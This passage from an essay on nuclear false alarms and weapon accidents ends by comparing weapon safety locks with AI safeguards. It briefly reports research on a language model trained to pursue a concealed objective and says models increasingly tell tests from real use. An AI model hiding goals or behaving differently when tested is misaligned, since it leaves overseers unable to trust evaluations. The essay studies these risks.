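The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a well-known story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack by 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time and said that other sensors showed no launches.

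Gates's account appears to describe November 1979, but the alarm on 9 November came mid-morning, Washington time. Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. Kimball puts the call on 3 June 1980. That date fits much better, because the alarm that day began at 2:26 a.m. and the fault behind it produced numbers made of twos and zeros.

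Notes released in 2020 make even the June date doubtful. Odom wrote of that night's conference call, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If he wrote this for Brzezinski, as he did many of his notes, the remark is odd, because he had supposedly phoned Brzezinski three times during the alarm. Brzezinski may have combined the June alarm with the call that woke Odom the previous October. The alarms are well documented, but the story that Carter was a minute from being woken rests on Brzezinski's memory years later, so it is weak evidence of how close the country came to retaliating.

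### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent integrated circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took any action.

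On 3 June the display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and then 200. The most detailed timetable is in Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). Within two minutes SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft, and they started the engines. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. The president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off and stopped there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

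Hart and Goldwater add that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. Because of the conference, the airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off, as standing procedures required. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

*False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a State Department memo, gives a much shorter duration of about three minutes for each of the alarms of 3 and 6 June. Brown's figures run from the first false display to the end of the alert, so three minutes may be roughly how long it took officers to decide that the data were wrong. They decided this because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

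After the 3 June false alarm, programmers installed a check meant to catch the error. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration as before to find the source. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault recurred, the check missed it, and SAC crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time the alarm ended without a threat assessment conference.

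The later changes were more thorough. NORAD took the missile numbers out of the filler message, added error-checking codes, and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. Investigators blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

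Odom did not think the military should investigate itself, so in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* he proposed an outside commission under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. He also wanted forces that could survive an attack and retaliate when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

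Much less documentation is available for the Soviet case. Most of what is known comes from Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, who described it to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999 and later to many others.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of a rocket. These satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Around the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up in a way the designers had not expected.

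The alarm reached Petrov's bunker south of Moscow, where the display showed one American missile and then four more. His job was to judge the warning and report it to his superiors. He could not launch anything himself. How important he was depends heavily on how much his superiors could see without him, which is unclear.

Petrov reported a false alarm. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which had only recently come into service. Ground radars showed nothing, but at first this meant little, because missiles from America would not have risen above the radars' horizon for several more minutes. Petrov later admitted he had been partly guessing.

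Programmers rewrote the software that was meant to filter out such reflections, and the Soviet Union later added satellites that watched from a different angle. Petrov's commanders praised him at first, but investigators then criticised him for not keeping a written log that night.

### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

The alarm on 25 January 1995 began with a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was bigger and flew higher than their earlier rockets, and on a Russian radar near Murmansk its early flight looked like that of a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could be dangerous, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar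 crews.

This alarm reached a higher level of command than the other four. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command. Some observers suspected him of exaggerating to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya, which was going badly. The alarm ended when radar showed the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia.

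Afterwards, officials revised the procedure for passing on launch notices. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to share early-warning data, but their planned joint centre in Moscow never opened.

The United States had faced a similar case in March 1980, when the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In both cases the sensors worked correctly, but it was unclear where the missile was going and why.

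### How often alarms occur

Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences for eighteen months, which shows how many warnings officers dismissed at each stage.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

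Officers held routine conferences when a sensor had picked up something that was not a threatening launch, or when they had moved or adjusted a sensor and expected odd readings. Errors inside the computers and communications equipment were a separate problem. NORAD estimated two or three a year, but it had kept no record of them before June 1980.

NORAD held 20,784 routine display conferences from 1977 to 1984. Arguments against nuclear weapons often cite this much larger figure as the number of false indications of missile attack produced by the American system, but it includes a great many events that nobody took for an attack. The 1,152 conferences about a possible threat in the same period, nearly three a week, are a better measure. Only six events in these records led to a threat assessment conference, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16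 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*.

Officials could also count very few false alarms. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of them. Three months later, a computer mistake in a radar system caused another threat assessment conference, which lasted seven minutes (Odom 1978, *Daily Report Item*).

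Seven, 1,152 and 20,784 are therefore counts of different things. The number of threat assessment conferences is probably the most useful for judging the risk of war, because officers began to move aircraft at that stage. Two conferences a year is still a lot for a system that a president might one day have to rely on when deciding within minutes whether to launch.

### Why false reports cannot be eliminated

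According to US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, the possibility of false reports "can never be eliminated". The instruction divides warning into detecting an event, deciding whether it is a threat, and notifying the command centres. Staff can adjust how many false reports come with each task. The military released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute in 2018, and the institute's director, Peter Hayes, published his analysis in July 2026.

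A satellite has to pick out the heat of a rocket against sunlight, the aurora and other interference, some of which looks like a rocket. If staff make the system less sensitive, it will produce fewer false reports but may miss a faint launch. No setting can prevent both errors as long as some harmless signals look the same as real ones.

Strategic Command balances speed against false alarms differently for different kinds of attack. Short-range missiles reach troops in a war zone within minutes, so commanders there accept more false alarms to get a faster warning. Warning of an attack on North America is supposed to be "unambiguous". But both kinds of warning use some of the same satellites and ground stations, and a fault in these could affect both. Hayes worries that a mistake in a regional war could now spread through the whole system in minutes. Hundreds of missiles may fly in a day of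 such a war, compared with six to twenty during a quiet shift at the American satellite control base.

In peacetime, the instruction requires operators of the regional warning system to take two separate actions to send a missile warning, such as pressing the release button twice, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may let them send it with one action. This exception applies only to regional warning, and Hayes reports no similar permission to drop dual phenomenology for warnings of an attack on North America. But the exception removes a check just when the people receiving a mistaken warning would be most inclined to believe it. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since 2011, though Hayes thinks its main principles still apply.

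### How much a second sensor adds

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real, based on how reliable the sensor is and how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days. If *p* is the probability of an attack that day before any alarm, the probability after one alarm is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

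On a quiet day *p* might be 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such days there would be one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. A second sensor with independent faults would give a false alarm on the same day as the first about ten times, so two alarms together would have about a 1 in 11, or 9 percent, chance of being real.

In a crisis *p* might be 1 in 100, and the same alarms would mean something very different.

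| What the sensors report | Quiet day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, second sensor not yet able to see | About 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent faults | About 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms, every fault shared | About 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarm, second sensor sees no attack | 0.001% | 1% |

The third row shows why the faults have to be independent. If everything that causes a false alarm in the first sensor also causes one in the second, the second alarm would follow the first whether or not there was an attack, so it adds no evidence. Even if only one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault, the probability of an attack after two alarms on a quiet day falls from 9 percent to about 0.9 percent.

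In 1979 and 1980 several command posts displayed an attack at once, but the false data all came from NORAD's computers, so the extra screens added no evidence. Officers could also check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, which helped because it showed no attack. This is the situation in the last row. Petrov's case was closer to the first row, because the radars could not yet have seen any missiles.

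Dual phenomenology does not help much when the rocket is real. A satellite and a radar may both correctly detect a research rocket without showing what it is for. In 1995, tracking the rocket's path helped, and the launch notice would have helped sooner if it had not gone missing.

The example also shows how much the interpretation of an alarm depends on political judgement. Two independent alarms would still be false ten times out of eleven on a quiet day, but almost certainly real in a crisis. An official who overestimated the danger of war could apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still make the disastrous mistake of treating a false alarm as real.

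### How close were the close calls?

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed 37 episodes in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017), 12 of them technical incidents, and concluded that few had come close to nuclear use, which he credits to careful leaders and effective controls. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report for Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, Patricia Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases, some from the Cuban missile crisis. They concluded instead that luck and individual judgement had prevented disaster several times, sometimes because people disobeyed their instructions.

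Petrov is the best-known example of individual judgement, but Tertrais's side can reasonably reply that Petrov could not start a war. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the radars would have shown within minutes that he was wrong. The Russian government made a similar argument in 2006, saying that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single warning system.

On the other hand, relations with the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey, and he believed another officer would have reported an attack. Even then, Soviet leaders may well have waited for the radars, but nobody can be sure without the Soviet records. The claim that Petrov saved the world, which is also common in writing about AI, and the claim that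 there was never any danger both go beyond the evidence.

The 1995 case fits Tertrais's view better. The radar crew reported what it saw, the warning went up to the president, and everyone waited until the rocket's path was clear. Nobody had to disobey an order. But Russia was also on fairly good terms with the United States, and its leaders had little reason to expect an attack. The same rocket would have been more dangerous in the autumn of 1983, even with the same radars and procedures.

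The two sides partly mean different things by "close". Tertrais mainly asks how many steps remained before a launch. By that measure the American alarms were not very close, since none of them reached a missile attack conference and Brown's documents show officers doubting them almost at once. Hart and Goldwater likewise denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues focus more on how easily events could have gone differently. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford whom the Archive cites, similarly argues that a false alarm could have been much more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

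Real launches could plausibly have coincided with the false alarm, since the Soviet tests near the Kuril Islands came less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have shown real launches while SAC's display showed hundreds of missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the warning. But they would still have seen that the numbers on their screens didn't match, and they would probably have had enough time to see where the real missiles were going, so a US launch would still have been unlikely.

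### What other countries have not disclosed

The American record is unusually open, but it came out slowly. In June 1980 Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but make repairs with "a minimum of publicity". The public did not learn of the six-second alarm on 28 May until decades later. Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without causing alerts, and Hayes found no recent public figures comparable to those from the 1980s.

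The other nuclear-armed states have published nothing like the Hart and Goldwater report. The two Russian cases became public because Petrov and his former commander talked after the Soviet Union collapsed, and because Yeltsin mentioned his nuclear briefcase. The known cases are therefore a minimum. They are also a poor guide to how often each country has false alarms, because the country with the most open archives appears to have had the most.

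Some of the other nuclear states may have had very few false alarms. A country with no early-warning satellites and no missiles on alert has fewer ways to produce a false alarm and less reason to act on one quickly. China is now building an early-warning system, and new systems seem especially prone to mistakes. The Thule radar had only just come into service when it detected the moon, and the Soviet satellites had been fully operational for about a year when they registered sunlight as missile launches.

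## Accident records: weapons, launch control and command

The United States has also published more than any other country about accidents with the weapons themselves. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 of them, mostly crashes and fires involving aircraft. A missile explosion in Arkansas in September 1980 prompted officials to compile it, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). Earlier official lists were shorter. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, count 17 accidents in the 1968 version and 27 in the version of 1977. ("Broken arrow" is the military's term for a serious weapon accident.)

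None of the 32 accidents produced even a partial nuclear explosion. The conventional explosives inside the bombs went off in eight of the first 22, but only the accidents at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland spread radioactive material widely.

The list covers one country and stops in 1980. The armed services followed different reporting rules in the early years, and the Department of Defense thought it possible, though unlikely, that an early accident was missing. Maggelet and Oskins point out that the list omits four launch accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962, although the Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them. It also omits lesser mishaps, such as a warhead that came off a Navy missile in 1966 and fell eight feet. As with the false alarms, the total depends heavily on what one counts. A 1970s study found that at least 1,200 American weapons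 were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, according to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*.

Many of the listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Early bombs had a removable core of nuclear material, and crews usually kept it outside the bomb until they needed it. In 14 of the first 22 entries, which run to March 1961, no weapon had a core inside it. One of these 14 entries is for a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean carrying two cores and no bomb.

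In the late 1950s the military began replacing these weapons with "sealed-pit" designs, which had the core built in. This made them ready for immediate use but removed the simplest protection against an accident. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the remaining risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

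### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over farmland near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after fuel began pouring from its right wing. The plane was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Three of the eight crew members died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

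To drop a Mark 39 in a war, the crew would pull out its safing pins with a lanyard and send a 28-volt signal to turn the bomb's arm/safe switch from "safe" to "arm". As the bomb left the aircraft, rods would slide out of it and trigger a small generator, which would start a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer. Once the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch would let current flow through the arm/safe switch to the rotary safing switch, which would connect the firing set, the device that sets off the explosives, to a high-voltage battery. The timer would start this battery, and a crush switch in the nose would fire the bomb when it hit the ground.

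Nobody had sent the arming signal, but as the aircraft came apart, the bomb bay twisted and pulled out the pins and then the rods, much as a deliberate drop would have.

| Component | Bomb that came down by parachute | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Generator and low-voltage battery | Operated | Operated |
| 42-second timer | Ran to the end | Ran 12–15 seconds before impact |
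| High-voltage battery | Started | Did not start |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed on "safe" | Pointed to "arm" after impact, but with broken contacts |
| Rotary safing switch | Did not operate | Destroyed on impact |
| Firing set | Not charged | Not charged |
| Crush switch in the nose | Crushed | Crushed |

The men who dug the free-falling bomb out of the mud were alarmed to find its switch pointing to "arm". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical parts of nuclear weapons, established that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the contacts. That bomb had no high voltage and could not have exploded. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a passage from Sandia's own 1987 safety review that wrongly states that the bomb's conventional explosives went off. The official list correctly records no explosion.

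Experts still disagree about the bomb with the parachute. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, reassessed the accident in 1969 and concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could credibly have turned the switch to "arm". In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, an engineer says switches of this kind had operated accidentally in "some 30-some incidents".

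Maggelet (2013) argues in *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation* that the bomb did not come at all close to a nuclear explosion. Two crew members in different parts of the aircraft had to complete at least 19 steps to arm and drop a bomb, and one of them controlled the power that turned the arm/safe switch. Maggelet also counts three safety switches that still blocked the current. He accepts that about three dozen accidental "arming" incidents occurred, but in every case only the switch moved and the firing set stayed uncharged.

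The last argument is weaker than it looks. In those incidents the bomb was not falling with its batteries running, whereas at Goldsboro nearly everything else needed to charge the firing set had already happened. The three switches were also not independent. The rotary safing switch took its power through the arm/safe switch, so it would probably have closed if the arm/safe switch had. The 19 steps describe how a crew arms a bomb on purpose, and the stray current Jones worried about would skip most of them.

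Another B-52 crashed at Yuba City, California, seven weeks later. Its bombs had an improved switch that should have kept even the low-voltage batteries off, but the batteries in one bomb came on anyway, probably because a damaged cable let current bypass the switch. The bombs did not explode, but stray currents evidently could occur in a crash. Nobody can say how likely a stray current was to reach the right wire at Goldsboro, because there is no record of how often these switches went through violent accidents without moving. It is probably fairest to say that a single component with a poor record prevented the explosion at Goldsboro.

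### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died, and the conventional explosives in some of the B-52's bombs detonated, scattering plutonium over the countryside. One bomb lay on the seabed for months. Two years later a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling there at all hours so that, if contact with the warning radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack was the cause. Sagan has pointed out that an accidental nuclear explosion at Thule could have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack might.

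Airborne alert ended in 1968. The Department of Defense names the accidents as one reason, along with the cost of the flights and the arrival of land-based missiles that could do the urgent part of the bombers' job. The accidents at Palomares and Thule also led to the safety review that produced the numerical criteria described below.

The Arkansas accident began when a technician near Damascus dropped a socket down the silo of a Titan II missile and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the fuel exploded, killing an airman and throwing the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents* lists it as the most recent known American accident of this kind. The Air Force retired its last Titan II in 1987, and its remaining missiles used solid fuel, which cannot leak in the same way.

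### October 1962

These accidents happened when neither country expected to fight. Mishaps also happened during the two weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, when both countries did expect to fight, and most of what is known about the American ones comes from Sagan's research.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the order for fighters with nuclear-armed rockets to take off. The pilots had been told that there would be no drills, so they had good reason to think war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

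On 27 October an American U-2 on an air-sampling flight to the North Pole strayed over Siberia because the aurora made it hard for the pilot to navigate by the stars. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet side could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. That same morning, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a real satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the warning was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

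The most famous incident took place on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, told for instance by George Mason University, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to load the torpedo and prepare to fire it at American ships, but Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, talked him out of it. Many people credit Arkhipov with preventing a world war.

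Arkhipov's only public account, a talk he gave in 1997, is less clear. The National Security Archive published it in English in 2022. He says that at night, while B-59 was on the surface to charge its batteries, American aircraft flew just above the conning tower, fired their guns past it and blinded the captain with searchlights. Arkhipov says the captain could have ordered an emergency dive and assumed that war had begun, but not that this happened. He does not mention his own part in the incident, and he uses the word "nuclear" only when complaining about a newspaper headline.

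Four other submariners say that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, but none of them saw the exchange on the conning tower. One of the four, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. In Ketov's version, Savitsky ordered a dive but could not get down the stairs because a signalling officer was in the way. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* reports that official Russian accounts insist the captain needed a direct order from Moscow.

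Arkhipov thought the story was a smear on the navy, so his reticence is not strong evidence that Savitsky gave no such order. Savitsky was exhausted and probably believed briefly that he was under attack. How close he came to firing is much less certain than the popular version implies. His crew would still have had to prepare the torpedo after he changed his mind about staying on the surface.

### Failures since the Cold War

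On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52, believing that the warheads were dummies. The crew flew them to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anybody noticed the mistake. The missiles were very unlikely to explode, but several successive checks meant to keep track of nuclear weapons had failed. The following year, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads after it emerged that the military had also shipped nuclear missile fuses to Taiwan by mistake.

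In October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the force, for most of an hour. Investigators blamed a badly seated circuit card. The Air Force said an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. If anything, the failure made a launch harder, but during a crisis officers might have wondered whether an enemy had caused it.

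The incident closest to an accidental attack occurred on 9 March 2022, when the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed no one. India took two days to acknowledge the launch and later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Pakistan's forces tracked the missile and did not retaliate. As at Goldsboro, one can credit either the restraint or the circumstances, since the two countries were not in a crisis and a single missile did not look like an attack.

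Russia is still developing liquid-fuelled missiles. In September 2024, satellite images showed a large crater where it had a test silo for its new Sarmat missile, probably because a missile had exploded in the silo. There is no sign that a warhead was involved. Russia has said very little about the incident, so outsiders would know almost nothing about it without the images.

### "Always" and "never"

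A government wants a nuclear weapon that always explodes when ordered and never explodes otherwise. Wellerstein, who credits this formulation to the journalist Eric Schlosser, notes that the two aims can conflict. Every extra switch that must close before a bomb explodes might fail to close in a war. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, concluded that as long as the military wanted weapons ready for use, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He reported that the Air Force already planned to lock the arming controls, and that other ideas under consideration included a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. He also feared that an accidental explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round" of a nuclear war.

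Permissive action links are coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. *Brush with Catastrophe?* reports that the number of accidents alarmed President Kennedy. In 1962 he ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops had physical access to many of them. Officers worried that they would be unable to fire if the code failed to arrive. Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command therefore set the codes on the Minuteman force to eight zeros, but the Air Force has denied this.

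A coded lock does not prevent a fire or a crash from setting off a weapon's conventional explosives. Designers address part of that danger by making weapons one-point safe, meaning that they give practically no nuclear yield if the explosives go off at any single point. This is possible because a nuclear explosion requires the explosives to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. Some early designs failed this standard. One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the bomb would detonate in the normal way.

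In the 1970s, Sandia responded to the Goldsboro accident by developing a safety system that combines strong links and weak links. The parts that fire the weapon sit behind a barrier that electricity can cross only through special switches, called strong links. The old switch turned when it received 28 volts, but strong links respond only to a long, specific pattern of pulses that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. Weak links are components inside the barrier that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fail at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the bomb before its strong links fail. Later weapons also use explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

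According to the National Security Archive, the review that followed Thule set a limit of one in a million on the annual risk of an accidental nuclear detonation for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, whether or not an accident had occurred. Weapon engineers usually quote the 1968 criteria differently, as a risk of at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million for each accident.

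### What a record without a nuclear explosion can prove

Suppose each accident had the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, independently of the others. The probability that *n* accidents cause no explosion is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 32 accidents, this is 5 percent when *p* is about 9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, we can therefore rule out a chance above about 9 percent per accident, but we can't rule out lower chances.

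The accidents were not really alike, though. Excluding the 14 that involved no weapon with a core leaves at most 18, which raises the limit to about 15 percent.

| Chance of a nuclear explosion per accident | Probability of none in 32 | Probability of none in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 83% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 9% | 5% | 18% |
| 15% | 0.6% | 5% |

Using the broader count of 1,200 weapons would lower the limit to about 0.25%, but most of those incidents were probably minor, and several weapons in one crash are not independent trials.

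The record is equally compatible with a chance of one in a million, but demonstrating that from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Engineers therefore have to support such a figure by working out what would have to go wrong and testing the parts separately. In the mid-1970s Sandia tried to do this for the existing stockpile and found that for some kinds of accident it could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were enough, because no accidental detonation had occurred. Sandia's experts found this disturbing, with good reason, because there had been far too few accidents to show that the chance was as low as one in a million.

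They later identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. These included the B28, the type of bomb involved in the Palomares and Thule crashes, and the B53, which was closely related to the Damascus warhead.

The total risk also depends on how often accidents happen, and here the improvement is easier to see. Of the 32 listed accidents, 22 had happened by March 1961. Grounding the armed bombers in 1968 removed the main source of crashes, and this didn't require knowing how likely a crash was to set off a bomb.

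### Locks for AI

The "permissive action link for AI" that Matheny hopes for could be a lock on access. A company can encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and require two people to approve any copy. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that AI processors could stop working unless their owner renews a licence. Engineers could build either without understanding what goes on inside the model, just as a coded lock doesn't depend on the physics of the bomb. But a nuclear weapon stays locked almost all the time, whereas an AI system is useful only while it is running, and a lock doesn't control what the system does once an authorised user has switched it on.

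Preventing accidents in a running AI system is more like the job of the strong links, which is much harder to copy. Sandia's engineers knew that the bomb could fire normally only if an electrical signal reached the detonators, so they could put a barrier around that path. AI developers adjust billions of numbers until a neural network's outputs score well in training, rather than designing the path from input to output, and nobody has found a part of the network that every harmful action has to pass through. Limiting a system's access to things like networks, passwords and payments is a partial substitute. But the same access makes the system useful, so limiting it creates a conflict between "always" and "never".

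It is easy to exaggerate the difference between how well people understand nuclear weapons and how well they understand neural networks. The designers of the Mark 39 understood every part of it, but did not foresee that a twisting bomb bay would pull out the pins. Researchers are also beginning to understand neural networks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps by which a model reached its answers, but their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about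 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Testing of AI models has improved too, but it faces a problem that Sandia did not have, because a bomb burns the same way in a test fire as in a crash. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Interpretability may help, since researchers can look inside the network for signs that it has recognised a test. But they cannot yet list the things that would have to go wrong and give a defensible probability for each, as weapon designers had to do under the 1968 criteria.

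## Organisation theory: whether accidents can be prevented

The Goldsboro accident set off several parts of a bomb together in a way its designers had not foreseen. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will always have accidents like this, however carefully people run them. Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, and concluded that good design and management can make up for human error. If Perrow's argument applies to AI, a well-run company will have fewer accidents than a careless one but will still have some, and its risk of accidents will also depend heavily on which systems it builds and what it connects them to.

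### Perrow's two axes

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves shut. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A lamp on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the lamp showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped from the reactor while the operators, following their training, cut back the emergency supply. More than half of the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow wrote that the operators could easily have handled any of these four failures separately.

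He called this a normal accident, meaning one that a system's complexity and tight coupling make unavoidable in the long run. Such accidents may still be rare. Most accidents are instead preventable failures of a single component.

Perrow's first axis is whether the parts of a system interact in simple or complex ways. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle stops the line, and everyone can see why. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one place can cause a puzzling fault somewhere else. The second axis is coupling, or how much slack there is between the parts. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because once part of it gives way nobody can isolate the damage. In a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, a colleague can take over if a lecturer falls ill, or the class can wait.

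Rules written in advance fail when interactions are complex, because nobody has foreseen the combination of faults. The people closest to the equipment have the best chance of working out what is wrong, so they need the freedom to improvise. But tight coupling leaves them no time to improvise, so the response has to be rehearsed and directed by someone who can see the whole system. An organisation running a system with both properties would have to be centralised and decentralised at once, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible. He concluded that people should abandon some of these systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

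Launch on warning creates the same dilemma. Firing the missiles in time requires a rehearsed procedure under one person's authority, while catching a false alarm depends on duty officers noticing that the numbers make no sense. De-alerting is the kind of remedy Perrow recommended, because it puts slack back into the system.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They and the organisational psychologist Karl Weick developed the idea of the high-reliability organisation, which runs a hazardous technology with very few accidents. Their examples included two US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the management of electricity grids. Roberts proposed that an organisation should qualify if it could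 have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not.

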